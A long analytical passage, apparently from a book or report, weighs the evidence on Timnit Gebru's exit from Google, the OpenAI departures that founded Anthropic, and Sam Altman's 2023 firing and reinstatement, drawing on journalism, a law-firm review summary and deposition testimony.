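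More than 200 Google employees had signed an open letter by the evening of 3 December, according to WGBH's *Google employees say scientist's ouster was unprecedented research censorship* (2020). By 15 December, over 2,600 employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed. The signatures show how many of Gebru's colleagues distrusted Google's account, but they are weak evidence about whether she resigned, because few signatories can have seen her exchange with Kacholia. Her own team went further and asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reinstate her and remove Kacholia from their chain of command.

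Google told staff on 19 February 2021 that the inquiry Pichai had promised was over, but declined to say what it had found, as Axios reported in *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Google also said it would start grading executives on diversity goals. Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to Bloomberg. His apology does not commit Google to either account of what happened.

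Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) is also carefully worded, using the phrase "after a prominent researcher left Google" without mentioning a resignation or a firing. The company added that it had changed its research review "to increase consistency and transparency" and appointed specialists to look at some sensitive exits. This comes close to an admission that Google had applied its review rules unevenly, as Gebru's colleagues had argued.

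Google fired Mitchell within hours of Dean's apology, according to VentureBeat's *Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell*. Simonite's sources inside Google said she had written a script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. The company had suspended her in January. In a statement for Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

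Google fired Mitchell, and only the reason is disputed. Both explanations could be true, since she may have broken the security rules while collecting evidence of discrimination. Google has not said how it treated other employees who copied files in bulk but had not criticised the company, which would help explain her firing. Her case does little to show whether Gebru resigned. Bengio, who had managed them both, left for Apple soon afterwards.

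### The version that lasted and the lessons people drew

Gebru's description quickly became the standard account. Most coverage from that winter and the following year uses "fired", "forced out" or "ouster", often in the headline. A few writers still presented the description as disputed. *Google overhauls ethical AI team*, for example, gives Gebru's "fired" alongside Google's later word, "exit".

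Researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, mostly concluded that companies can't be trusted to police themselves. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a friend of Gebru's who had moved to the Mozilla Foundation, told Simonite that "true accountability needs to come from the outside". Meredith Whittaker of New York University told Vice that researchers and tech workers should form unions. Luke Stark, at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. Gebru, who was more moderate than some of her supporters, told MIT Technology Review that companies could keep employing ethics researchers, but that there had to be more independent research, outside oversight and legal protection for whistleblowers.

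People concerned mainly with catastrophic risk seem to have paid less attention to the case, perhaps because it wasn't about the dangers that worried them most. Gebru had written a few years earlier that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world". One person who did comment was Jack Clark, who had recently left OpenAI and became a co-founder of Anthropic. The Next Web (2021) quoted him asking why anyone would collaborate with Google if "some invisible group of people" could intervene in a joint paper. One remark doesn't show what the whole field thought, but Clark's objection was narrower than Raji's. Google could have met it by naming its reviewers, as Gebru had asked Kacholia to do, whereas Raji wanted accountability that did not depend on Google.

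## The 2020–21 departures from OpenAI that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, told colleagues at a staff meeting in December 2020 that he was leaving. His sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, left too, along with nearly a dozen others. Jack Clark was one of them, and Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* also names Chris Olah and Catherine Olsson. They announced Anthropic in May 2021. Unlike with Gebru's exit from Google, nobody disputes that these people resigned. But the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their former colleagues, explain the resignations very differently.

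The journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* gives one of the fullest accounts of the departures, reports that OpenAI lost about a third of the team that had scaled up GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 summarised her account in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

### From warm words to "mendacious"

OpenAI (2020) announced the departures on 29 December, naming only Dario Amodei among those leaving. It said he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". OpenAI also quoted some of what Amodei had told staff at a meeting, including "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence". In Hao's account of that meeting, Altman then asked everyone who was resigning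 to leave the call.

The warmth is weak evidence of how well people were getting on, because departing executives are usually polite and Daniela Amodei was negotiating the group's exit through lawyers. In the announcement, Altman said that OpenAI's focus on safety research had "never been stronger", which hints at trouble because it reads like a reply to a criticism that nobody had yet made in public.

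In its first announcement, on 28 May 2021, Anthropic spoke of building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". The same day, Waters and Kruppa (2021) reported in the Financial Times article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* that, according to two people familiar with the split, it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's 2019 investment. In a March 2022 interview, the Amodeis still avoided criticising OpenAI. Dario said they had been making a "focused bet" on scale and safety inside a larger organisation, and had wanted an organisation that did nothing else.

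Dario Amodei grew blunter as the companies became rivals. In November 2024 he said he had wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. In 2026 he called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff and accused Altman of "a pattern of behavior" that he had often seen. Then in June he told Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as Business Today (2026) reported.

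Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes how the two companies had by then briefly discussed a merger, in 2023, and were racing each other to the stock market. Amodei may have thought all this in 2020 and felt free to say it only later. The rivalry may also have made him remember events more negatively. Private papers from his time at OpenAI are the obvious place to look for an answer.

### The notes in The New Yorker

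In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They had seen more than 200 pages of documents related to Amodei, including emails, memos and private notes titled "My Experience with OpenAI". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of these papers and Sutskever's memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz found no single item that proved the case against Altman.

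The line from Amodei's notes that has attracted the most attention, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," is quoted without a date. Amodei took notes for years, wrote some of them well after the events, and may have kept adding to them after he left OpenAI. The date matters a great deal because if he wrote the line in 2020, his distrust of Altman came before their rivalry, whereas a line from 2023 would show what the head of a competitor thought of Altman.

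The notes are also better evidence of Amodei's opinions than of Altman's words. According to the notes, Altman told the Amodeis in early 2020 that he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied telling him anything like that, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior".

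Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal described the same meeting in a March 2026 article that To Vima reprinted. In her version, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which is much closer to "political behavior" than to a coup. Her account otherwise matches the notes, but she may have relied on people who had read them or heard the story from the Amodeis, so the two articles can't be counted as independent evidence. An account from the unnamed executive could help more than either article.

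### The Microsoft deal

Amodei has rejected the Financial Times' explanation. He told Fridman it was "false" that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, although he conceded that there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He also denied objecting to commercialisation, pointing out that he had helped to build GPT-3 and bring it to market.

Amodei sounds much less relaxed about the Microsoft deal in his private papers. He had helped to pitch it to Bill Gates, and he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand was that OpenAI keep the promise in its charter to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just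 betrayed," he recalled. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Hao reports that some of Amodei's team had a different complaint about the same deal. They believed Microsoft had received wider access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them, and they worried that OpenAI would struggle to stop Microsoft from using a model that turned out to be unsafe. According to 中国企业家杂志, Hao drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. Members of the team knew what Altman had told them, but they may not have known exactly what the contract allowed. Their worry looked more realistic by September 2020, when Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Hao writes that Microsoft also gained access to the model's weights, the numbers that make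 up a trained model, and could build the model into its own products.

Still, Amodei stayed for nearly a year and a half after the deal. He even proposed training GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was going to supply, which he probably would not have done if he had found Microsoft's money intolerable. More plausibly, the deal mattered because it made him distrust Altman, which would reconcile his notes with what he told Fridman. But "false" is too simple an answer about a deal that he thought had gutted the charter. He also had a reason to play down the deal, because Anthropic had itself raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon by September 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported.

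### The fight over releasing GPT-3

Hao describes a serious disagreement about safety during 2020. Amodei wanted OpenAI to build a technical lead and use the time to study the risks before releasing anything. Altman and Brockman wanted to sell access to GPT-3 through an API, which would let outside developers use the model without getting a copy of it. The staff who ran the project thought this was a cautious way to start, because OpenAI could choose its customers and learn how people misused the model. The safety team wanted more testing.

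A rumour that Google was about to release a model of the same size made further delay seem pointless, and OpenAI opened the API in June 2020 without a content filter. Google's model did not appear. The safety team then pressed for repairs, while the product staff wanted growth. A single message from the product side could bring dozens of worried replies, and one manager complained that the discussions seemed to follow a manual for wrecking an organisation.

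Amodei also pushed the company to move faster. Some researchers thought it would be more prudent to make the models bigger in steps, but he argued for going straight to GPT-3. His team also kept private channels and documents that even other executives couldn't open. Employees on other teams resented losing computing power and no longer being able to see the company's most important research.

### Authority, credit and Greg Brockman

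Hagey's article makes the split look much more like an ordinary office feud. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, most of whom she doesn't name. They could have seen the quarrels, but many would have taken sides.

The trouble started in 2017, when Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what every employee had contributed, and OpenAI then fired between 10% and 20% of its staff of 60. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. He considered quitting when Brockman raised the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China.

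After Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He later learned that Altman had told both men they could dismiss him as chief executive. This is one of the better-supported complaints against Altman, because all three parties to the arrangement confirmed it to Farrow and Marantz. Brockman called it informal and said Altman had insisted on it for selfless reasons.

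Dario Amodei later kept Brockman off the language-model project. Daniela, who helped to lead it, offered to step down rather than let him join. Dario was angry that Altman and Brockman had not told him about a meeting with Barack Obama, and felt that Altman underplayed his work. When he asked for a promotion in 2019, Altman agreed and emailed the board that Dario would receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Chief executives don't usually put such terms in writing to a board, which suggests that people had been fighting about them.

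By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to review one another. Brockman wrote that Daniela abused her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point. If the processes included safety checks, the argument was partly about safety.

Towards the end of the year, Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Sutskever described a bigger demand in his 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors, writing that Amodei wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records him saying in October 2025 that the conditions were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright, but also admitting that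 he did not have "precise enough knowledge" of them. Sutskever had led research alongside Amodei, so he stood to lose from the arrangement he described.

Brockman prefers a more philosophical explanation. He remembers a conversation in early 2016 at the San Francisco house that Dario and Daniela shared with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's future husband. Brockman thought AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Dario thought they should tell the government first about sensitive subjects. Brockman came to see this as a core difference between the companies. It may be, but Dario joined OpenAI a few months after the conversation and stayed for more than four years.

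### Did they simply want their own company?

Some of Altman's defenders told Farrow and Marantz that Amodei was a failed rival for Altman's job. A remark Amodei made in 2022 slightly supports this view. He said he had wanted an organisation that could make all its strategic decisions around one bet. According to Hao, Amodei and his closest colleagues also thought that training costs would keep rising and that the chance to start a new laboratory would not last.

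That explains the timing well, but not the whole split. Amodei apparently told Altman what it would take to keep him, which he didn't need to do if he was determined to found a company. On the other hand, reporting to the board would have freed him from Altman's authority over research. He may have wanted independence and not much minded whether he got it inside or outside OpenAI.

### Did they leave over safety?

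The usual account, that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, is more incomplete than wrong. Fortune (2026) also lists commercialisation and Altman's leadership style. OpenAI's managers were fighting about how to release a powerful model safely, and the people on one side of that fight were the core of the group that left. But they were also fighting about who would make such decisions, and Amodei's reported terms for staying all concerned who would have that authority.

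Those terms are weak evidence for either explanation, because someone who wanted status and someone who didn't trust Altman with safety would both ask to report to the board and be rid of a rival.

Anthropic's later conduct is more informative. The company later said that it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research. According to the Reuters story as printed in Daily Sabah, OpenAI heard a rumour about the chatbot that November and rushed out ChatGPT in two weeks. People who cared mainly about credit or money would have been less likely to hold back such a product. Anthropic may also have had technical or commercial reasons for waiting, so the delay supports the safety explanation but doesn't prove it. On the departures themselves, Reuters mostly adds that many OpenAI employees saw them as a rebuke of Altman's approach, which is good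 evidence of how staff felt but not of what the founders intended.

The best document from the time is probably a memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. Hagey reports that it contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI among the market companies and thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo supports the view that he objected to OpenAI's priorities, including how commercial it had become, whatever he later said about commercialisation. It was also an argument for the kind of organisation he was about to start.

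Documents support much of the background: the promotion and its odd terms, the exclusive licence, and Amodei's dissatisfaction with a company built around products. Outsiders know most of the private documents only through journalists' excerpts. The claims that Altman denied the Microsoft provision and invented a source for the supposed plot rest mainly on Amodei's account and the recollections of people close to him. He and his co-founders have an interest in that account because they now run a competitor. Its staff privately call their brand strategy the "healthy alternative", Hagey reports, and the seven co-founders were splitting about $200 billion almost evenly, according to an October 2026 headline in Fortune. Altman and Brockman have the opposite interest, since an exit caused by ambition would embarrass OpenAI less than one caused by its own dishonesty.

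The 2019 contract could show whether Microsoft had the power to block a merger and how much access it had bought, but not why anyone left. The most useful documents on that question would be the complaints that Amodei and several others made to the board in autumn 2020, which Hao mentions, and the messages about what might persuade them to stay. If Altman offered real limits on releases and Amodei still left because he would have to work with Brockman, the feud mattered more. If Altman offered Amodei the authority he wanted and Amodei refused because OpenAI would go on releasing models too quickly, the founders' account would be much stronger. Amodei also discussed the decision with a friend from graduate school before he approached his colleagues. A dated message to that friend might be better evidence still, because Amodei had no company to promote yet and would not have been trying to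 win over the board.

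## Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023: the first explanations

OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Much of the fight took place in public posts and statements, so the order of events is fairly clear, but the reasons for the firing were much harder to determine. The directors explained their decision in one sentence, and by the end of 2023 at least six explanations were circulating.

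### The five days

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November to dismiss Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's later reporting. They announced the decision the next afternoon, saying it followed "a deliberative review process", and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, quit the same day. *AI coup* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) cites a report in The Information that three more people, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki, also quit that day.

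Murati ran the company for two days, during which she pushed for the return of Altman and Brockman. At one meeting, she and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. On Sunday 19 November, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, replaced her. He held the post until Tuesday, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

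On Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues". More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it. So did Sutskever, who had voted for the firing but said he regretted his role in it, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The threat may have been partly a bluff. Hays and colleagues later reported that employees "really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft", according to a headline in gwern's bibliography of the crisis. Employees also had money at stake, because the firing had endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said staff heard early on that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back immediately. She added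 that people with terrible experiences of him were afraid to speak about them. She was explaining why almost everyone had rejected her own decision, so her account of their motives needs some caution.

The two sides reached a deal on 21 November, and Altman formally returned on 29 November. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair of the new board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined it. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Fortune (2023) called the new board more favourable to Altman, but neither Altman nor Brockman initially regained his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

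### Six explanations

The board said that Altman had not been candid with it. Unlike the rival theories, this explanation came from the people who had made the decision, but they gave the public no examples. Employees heard two explanations and were "unconvinced and furious", according to another headline by Hays. Better support came in December, when the journalist Nitasha Tiku reported that senior employees had complained to the board about Altman and described him as psychologically abusive.

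Outsiders probably found a dispute over safety the easiest explanation to believe, given OpenAI's mission and Sutskever's role as co-leader of the Superalignment team. Victor and colleagues reported that employees had been disagreeing about safety before the firing. But Shear, who had asked about the directors' reasoning before taking the job, said publicly that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

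A more dramatic explanation involved Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an OpenAI research project. Tong and colleagues reported for Reuters that researchers had warned the board about an AI breakthrough before the firing. The story relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI would not say what Q* was, which kept the speculation going. The research may well have been real and the warning sincere, but that does not mean either influenced the directors. Toner did not include Q* among the examples she gave in 2024.

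Some of Altman's supporters blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. Toner and McCauley both had ties to it. Two days before the firing, executives in a Slack channel that included Sutskever were discussing their worry that the press would portray OpenAI as a company of effective altruists. Hagey's article opens with the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman at dinner that effective altruists had taken over the company. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi calls Thiel's claim false and irrelevant to the firing. He is hardly neutral, since he shares many of the movement's fears about AI and thinks Altman deserved to go. Still, the movement's influence does little to explain why D'Angelo and Sutskever voted with Toner and McCauley, or why senior employees had been complaining about how Altman managed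 them.

The fifth explanation was a quarrel over a paper that Toner and her co-authors published in October 2023. The paper, written for policymakers, seemed to criticise OpenAI and to treat Anthropic more favourably. Altman told Toner that she had harmed the company, which US regulators were investigating at the time. She told the board that she wished she had phrased parts of the paper better.

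The last explanation was personal rivalry. The New York Times reported that the directors had been feuding for more than a year, partly over who should fill the board's empty seats. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, called it the first reporting he had seen that offered "a glimmer of an explanation". The newspaper also compared Sutskever's frustration with that of the scientist who had left to start Anthropic, and said that scientist and other researchers had earlier tried to get the board to remove Altman. Hagey later reported that Altman had promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could direct OpenAI's research, and that this was when Sutskever began looking for a way to replace him.

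The paper is hard to separate from the feud because each vote on the board mattered so much. The board had three company executives, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three independent directors, including Toner. Without her, the executives would have had a three-to-two majority, and Altman could have hoped to fill the empty seats with people he liked.

### Why the directors kept quiet

Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers before the firing, because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them. That secrecy explains why the firing came as a surprise, but not why they stayed silent afterwards. She was later advised to say little until OpenAI's investigation had finished. In December 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023) reported her statement that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her.

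Hagey's account is more helpful on the first weekend. According to a passage from her book quoted by manton (2025), the directors felt they could not reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati. They had "banked on Murati calming employees" while they looked for a permanent chief executive, but she led the revolt.

According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, Murati's complaints were mostly about management. Brockman reported to her but went to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed. When she raised her concerns with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. In *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai writes that Sutskever then telephoned Toner and referred her to Murati. Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders, and thezvi presumes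 that Murati was among them.

Murati had earlier denied much of this. According to *OpenAI The Board Expands*, she strongly rejected a March 2024 New York Times report that she and Sutskever had been major sources for the board. Her denial and Hagey's account conflict less if she had complained about Altman without wanting him fired, which would also fit her behaviour over the weekend.

According to Hagey, when the directors asked Murati to replace Altman, they did not tell even her why they had fired him. As thezvi points out, wanting to protect her cannot explain this. Perhaps they assumed she knew, since so much of the evidence had come from her.

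The directors' silence let people assume whichever motive they already found plausible, and the directors could not rule any of them out without saying more. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, published after Hagey's revelations, asked whether it would have mattered if the public had known at the time. It might have mattered to the executives who gave the board half an hour to explain itself. But Murati already knew much of the evidence and still worked to bring Altman back, so an explanation might not have been enough.

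### The WilmerHale review

Altman agreed to an internal investigation as part of his return. Taylor and Summers made up the committee that oversaw it. According to OpenAI, they interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, with Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin leading the work. Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in the firing, so they were not judging their own decision. But both had joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman, and a finding that he should have stayed fired would have reopened the crisis they had joined to resolve.

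WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary only a few paragraphs long. It gives these findings:

- A loss of trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing.
- The board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
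- Worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products did not prompt the decision, and neither did its finances, how fast it was developing AI or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
- They acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer.
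- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding, that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal, leaves open whether the board had good reason to dismiss him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) omitted this distinction from its headline, although the article said only that he was cleared of wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, gave more space to the criticism of the directors.

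The finding about the November statement is awkward for Altman, because the main reason the statement gave for dismissing him was that he had not been candid. WilmerHale may have meant only that the directors sincerely believed this. The summary does not include a finding on whether he misled them, which was the point in dispute. Taylor told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust", which leaves open who was at fault. The summary is also hard to reconcile with the board's claim of "a deliberative review process", because WilmerHale found that the board had not conducted a full inquiry.

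Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker in 2026 that the law firm WilmerHale had produced no written report. Readers in 2024 had reason to think that OpenAI was holding back a longer document, because OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) said that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI had published only a summary.

The defence of not producing a written report is that Taylor and Summers did not need one. According to the 2024 summary, WilmerHale had briefed them several times, and they had to recommend whether to keep Altman. Lawyers also have reason to avoid putting findings in writing, because opponents and officials may later demand the documents. By early 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors.

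Spoken briefings may have been enough for two directors making one decision, but they are much less useful to anyone who wants to check the summary, including directors who joined later. The review drew on more than 30,000 documents, but the company, which wanted the matter closed, published only the conclusions.

The board endorsed Altman and Brockman, gave Altman his seat back and elected three new directors. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. These changes suggest that the new directors saw some weaknesses in how OpenAI had been run, whatever they thought of the firing.

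### What the former directors said later

Toner and McCauley spoke out in May 2024, after the review had closed. In an essay for The Economist on 26 May, they stood by the firing and wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety protocols. They also reported that senior leaders had complained of a "toxic culture of lying". Two days later, The TED AI Show published an interview with Toner, which Fortune (2024) described as her first long one since the investigation. She said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright to the board.

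The programme sent Altman a transcript, but Taylor replied instead. He cited the WilmerHale findings and said that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. On 30 May he and Summers answered the essay in The Economist. Kachwala (2024) reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact.

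That is evidence of how Altman treated two new directors after a crisis over his candour, but it is little evidence of how he had treated their predecessors. The critic Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, also accused Taylor and Summers of answering a claim the old board had never made, that there was an immediate safety threat. He has a point, but Toner and McCauley had themselves raised safety protocols, so it was reasonable for their successors to address safety.

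Toner's specific examples are more useful than either essay, because people can check them.

Helen Toner said that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched in November 2022. Taylor and Summers did not deny this, but replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). Her example is therefore well supported, but it is a poor example of dishonesty, because Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention to the directors.

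In November 2023 Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 before its release, wrote that the board had not tried the model and was unaware of ways around its safeguards. His account supports Toner's complaint that directors lacked information they needed, but it doesn't show that Altman was to blame, since the directors could have asked to use the model.

The OpenAI Startup Fund is a stronger case. Altman personally owned this $175 million fund, so OpenAI's investors would not have shared in its profits. Toner said Altman never told the board that he owned it, while constantly claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Altman said that he made nothing from the fund and that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. His ownership is undisputed, because Primack reported it in early 2024 and OpenAI soon removed him as owner. He may have made nothing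 from the fund, but the directors still needed to know that he owned it.

Toner also said that after her paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave, when McCauley had said no such thing. Transformer notes that Toner's claim matches earlier reports in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, but those newspapers may have got the story from the same former directors. If Toner's claim is true, it is the most serious example, since Altman would have been deceiving one director in order to remove another.

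The timing counts against the theory that the paper caused the firing. Toner said the attempt to remove her came in late October 2023, when the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman. Around the same time, two executives sent the board screenshots and other documents that, she said, showed him lying and manipulating people. She complained that the executives had since tried to play down what they had told it.

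As another example, she said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Hagey described a case from winter 2022, when Altman told directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release, had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that the DSB had approved only one. Its records should show what it approved, but not whether Altman knew he was wrong.

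Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Her readers disagree about Altman's role. According to thezvi, he allowed the test and did not tell the directors about the breach, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that he failed to tell them.

If Toner and Hagey are right about the safety reviews, the candour and safety explanations overlap. The directors were supposed to check that OpenAI followed its own safety rules, and they could not do that if the chief executive reported approvals that did not exist. WilmerHale's finding on product safety could still be correct, because the directors may have distrusted Altman's reports without thinking any particular product was dangerous.

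## Altman's dismissal: what sworn testimony added in 2025 and 2026

Until late 2025, the public knew the case against Altman mostly from unnamed sources and from interviews with the directors who had fired him. Most of the people involved then testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so no court has ruled on whether Altman misled his board. But the testimony shows where the directors' evidence came from, and suggests that no one checked much of it.

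### Sutskever's two memos

Lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, after he had left OpenAI and founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had told the three independent directors before the firing that Altman lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another. One of the directors, "most likely" D'Angelo, then asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever could not remember the exact words, and thought all three might have asked together.

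The directors had already heard the argument against Altman and wanted material to support it, so Ilya Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo written to make that case. It accuses Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss him.

He sent the memo only to those three because only they had taken part in the discussions. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. His fears may have been reasonable, but Altman, who was best placed to point out mistakes in the memo, had no chance to do so.

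Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it had not been feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the jury he had gathered evidence for about a year. The deposition suggests he was less organised, thinking about it for a long time and then putting together a document on request. In both accounts, he wanted to remove Altman long before the Q* rumours of November 2023.

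He wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent it to the board too. His lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's lawyers, who, they said, had never asked for it. This second memo may explain why Farrow and Marantz, in The New Yorker, describe roughly seventy pages of material from Sutskever. If it ran to about 18 pages, the two memos together would come to that length. But Sutskever did not give its length in his testimony, and the journalists may have counted attachments or seen a different version.

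### Where the evidence came from

Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. They included texts between Altman and Brockman, and her written review of Altman. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo and asked Sutskever how he knew each thing it said.

Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran before OpenAI, "pushed out" Altman for creating chaos and pitting people against each other. Murati had told him this, repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and he did not ask Brockman. "It didn't occur to me," he said, adding that he had "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

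In the memo, Sutskever had suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, such as the OpenAI executive Bob McGrew. He didn't know whether anyone had followed up, and he didn't recall discussing it with the other directors.

Some of the evidence was stronger because it was partly firsthand. Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run", and he had heard directly what Altman told him. His account supports Hagey's report that Altman promised both men control of research. But a chief executive who avoids confrontation might make incompatible promises without planning to deceive anyone. Murati described Altman in much this way at the trial, saying he told people what they wanted to hear.

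The screenshots are also contemporaneous documents, and Murati passing them on doesn't make them less genuine, but she chose them, so they may be unrepresentative. The directors heard complaints from both Sutskever and Murati, which would have looked like two senior people independently reaching the same conclusion, but on many points Sutskever was only repeating what she had told him.

Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". His criticism agrees with WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted in a hurry and without a full inquiry.

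He had reasons to go easy on Altman, since he still owned a stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he confirmed that the memo stated his view at the time, and he told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". His testimony is strong evidence that he sincerely distrusted Altman, though it makes some of his reasons for that distrust look weaker.

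### Did a model skip the Deployment Safety Board?

The weakness of secondhand evidence matters most in a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Sutskever's memo covered the dispute in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

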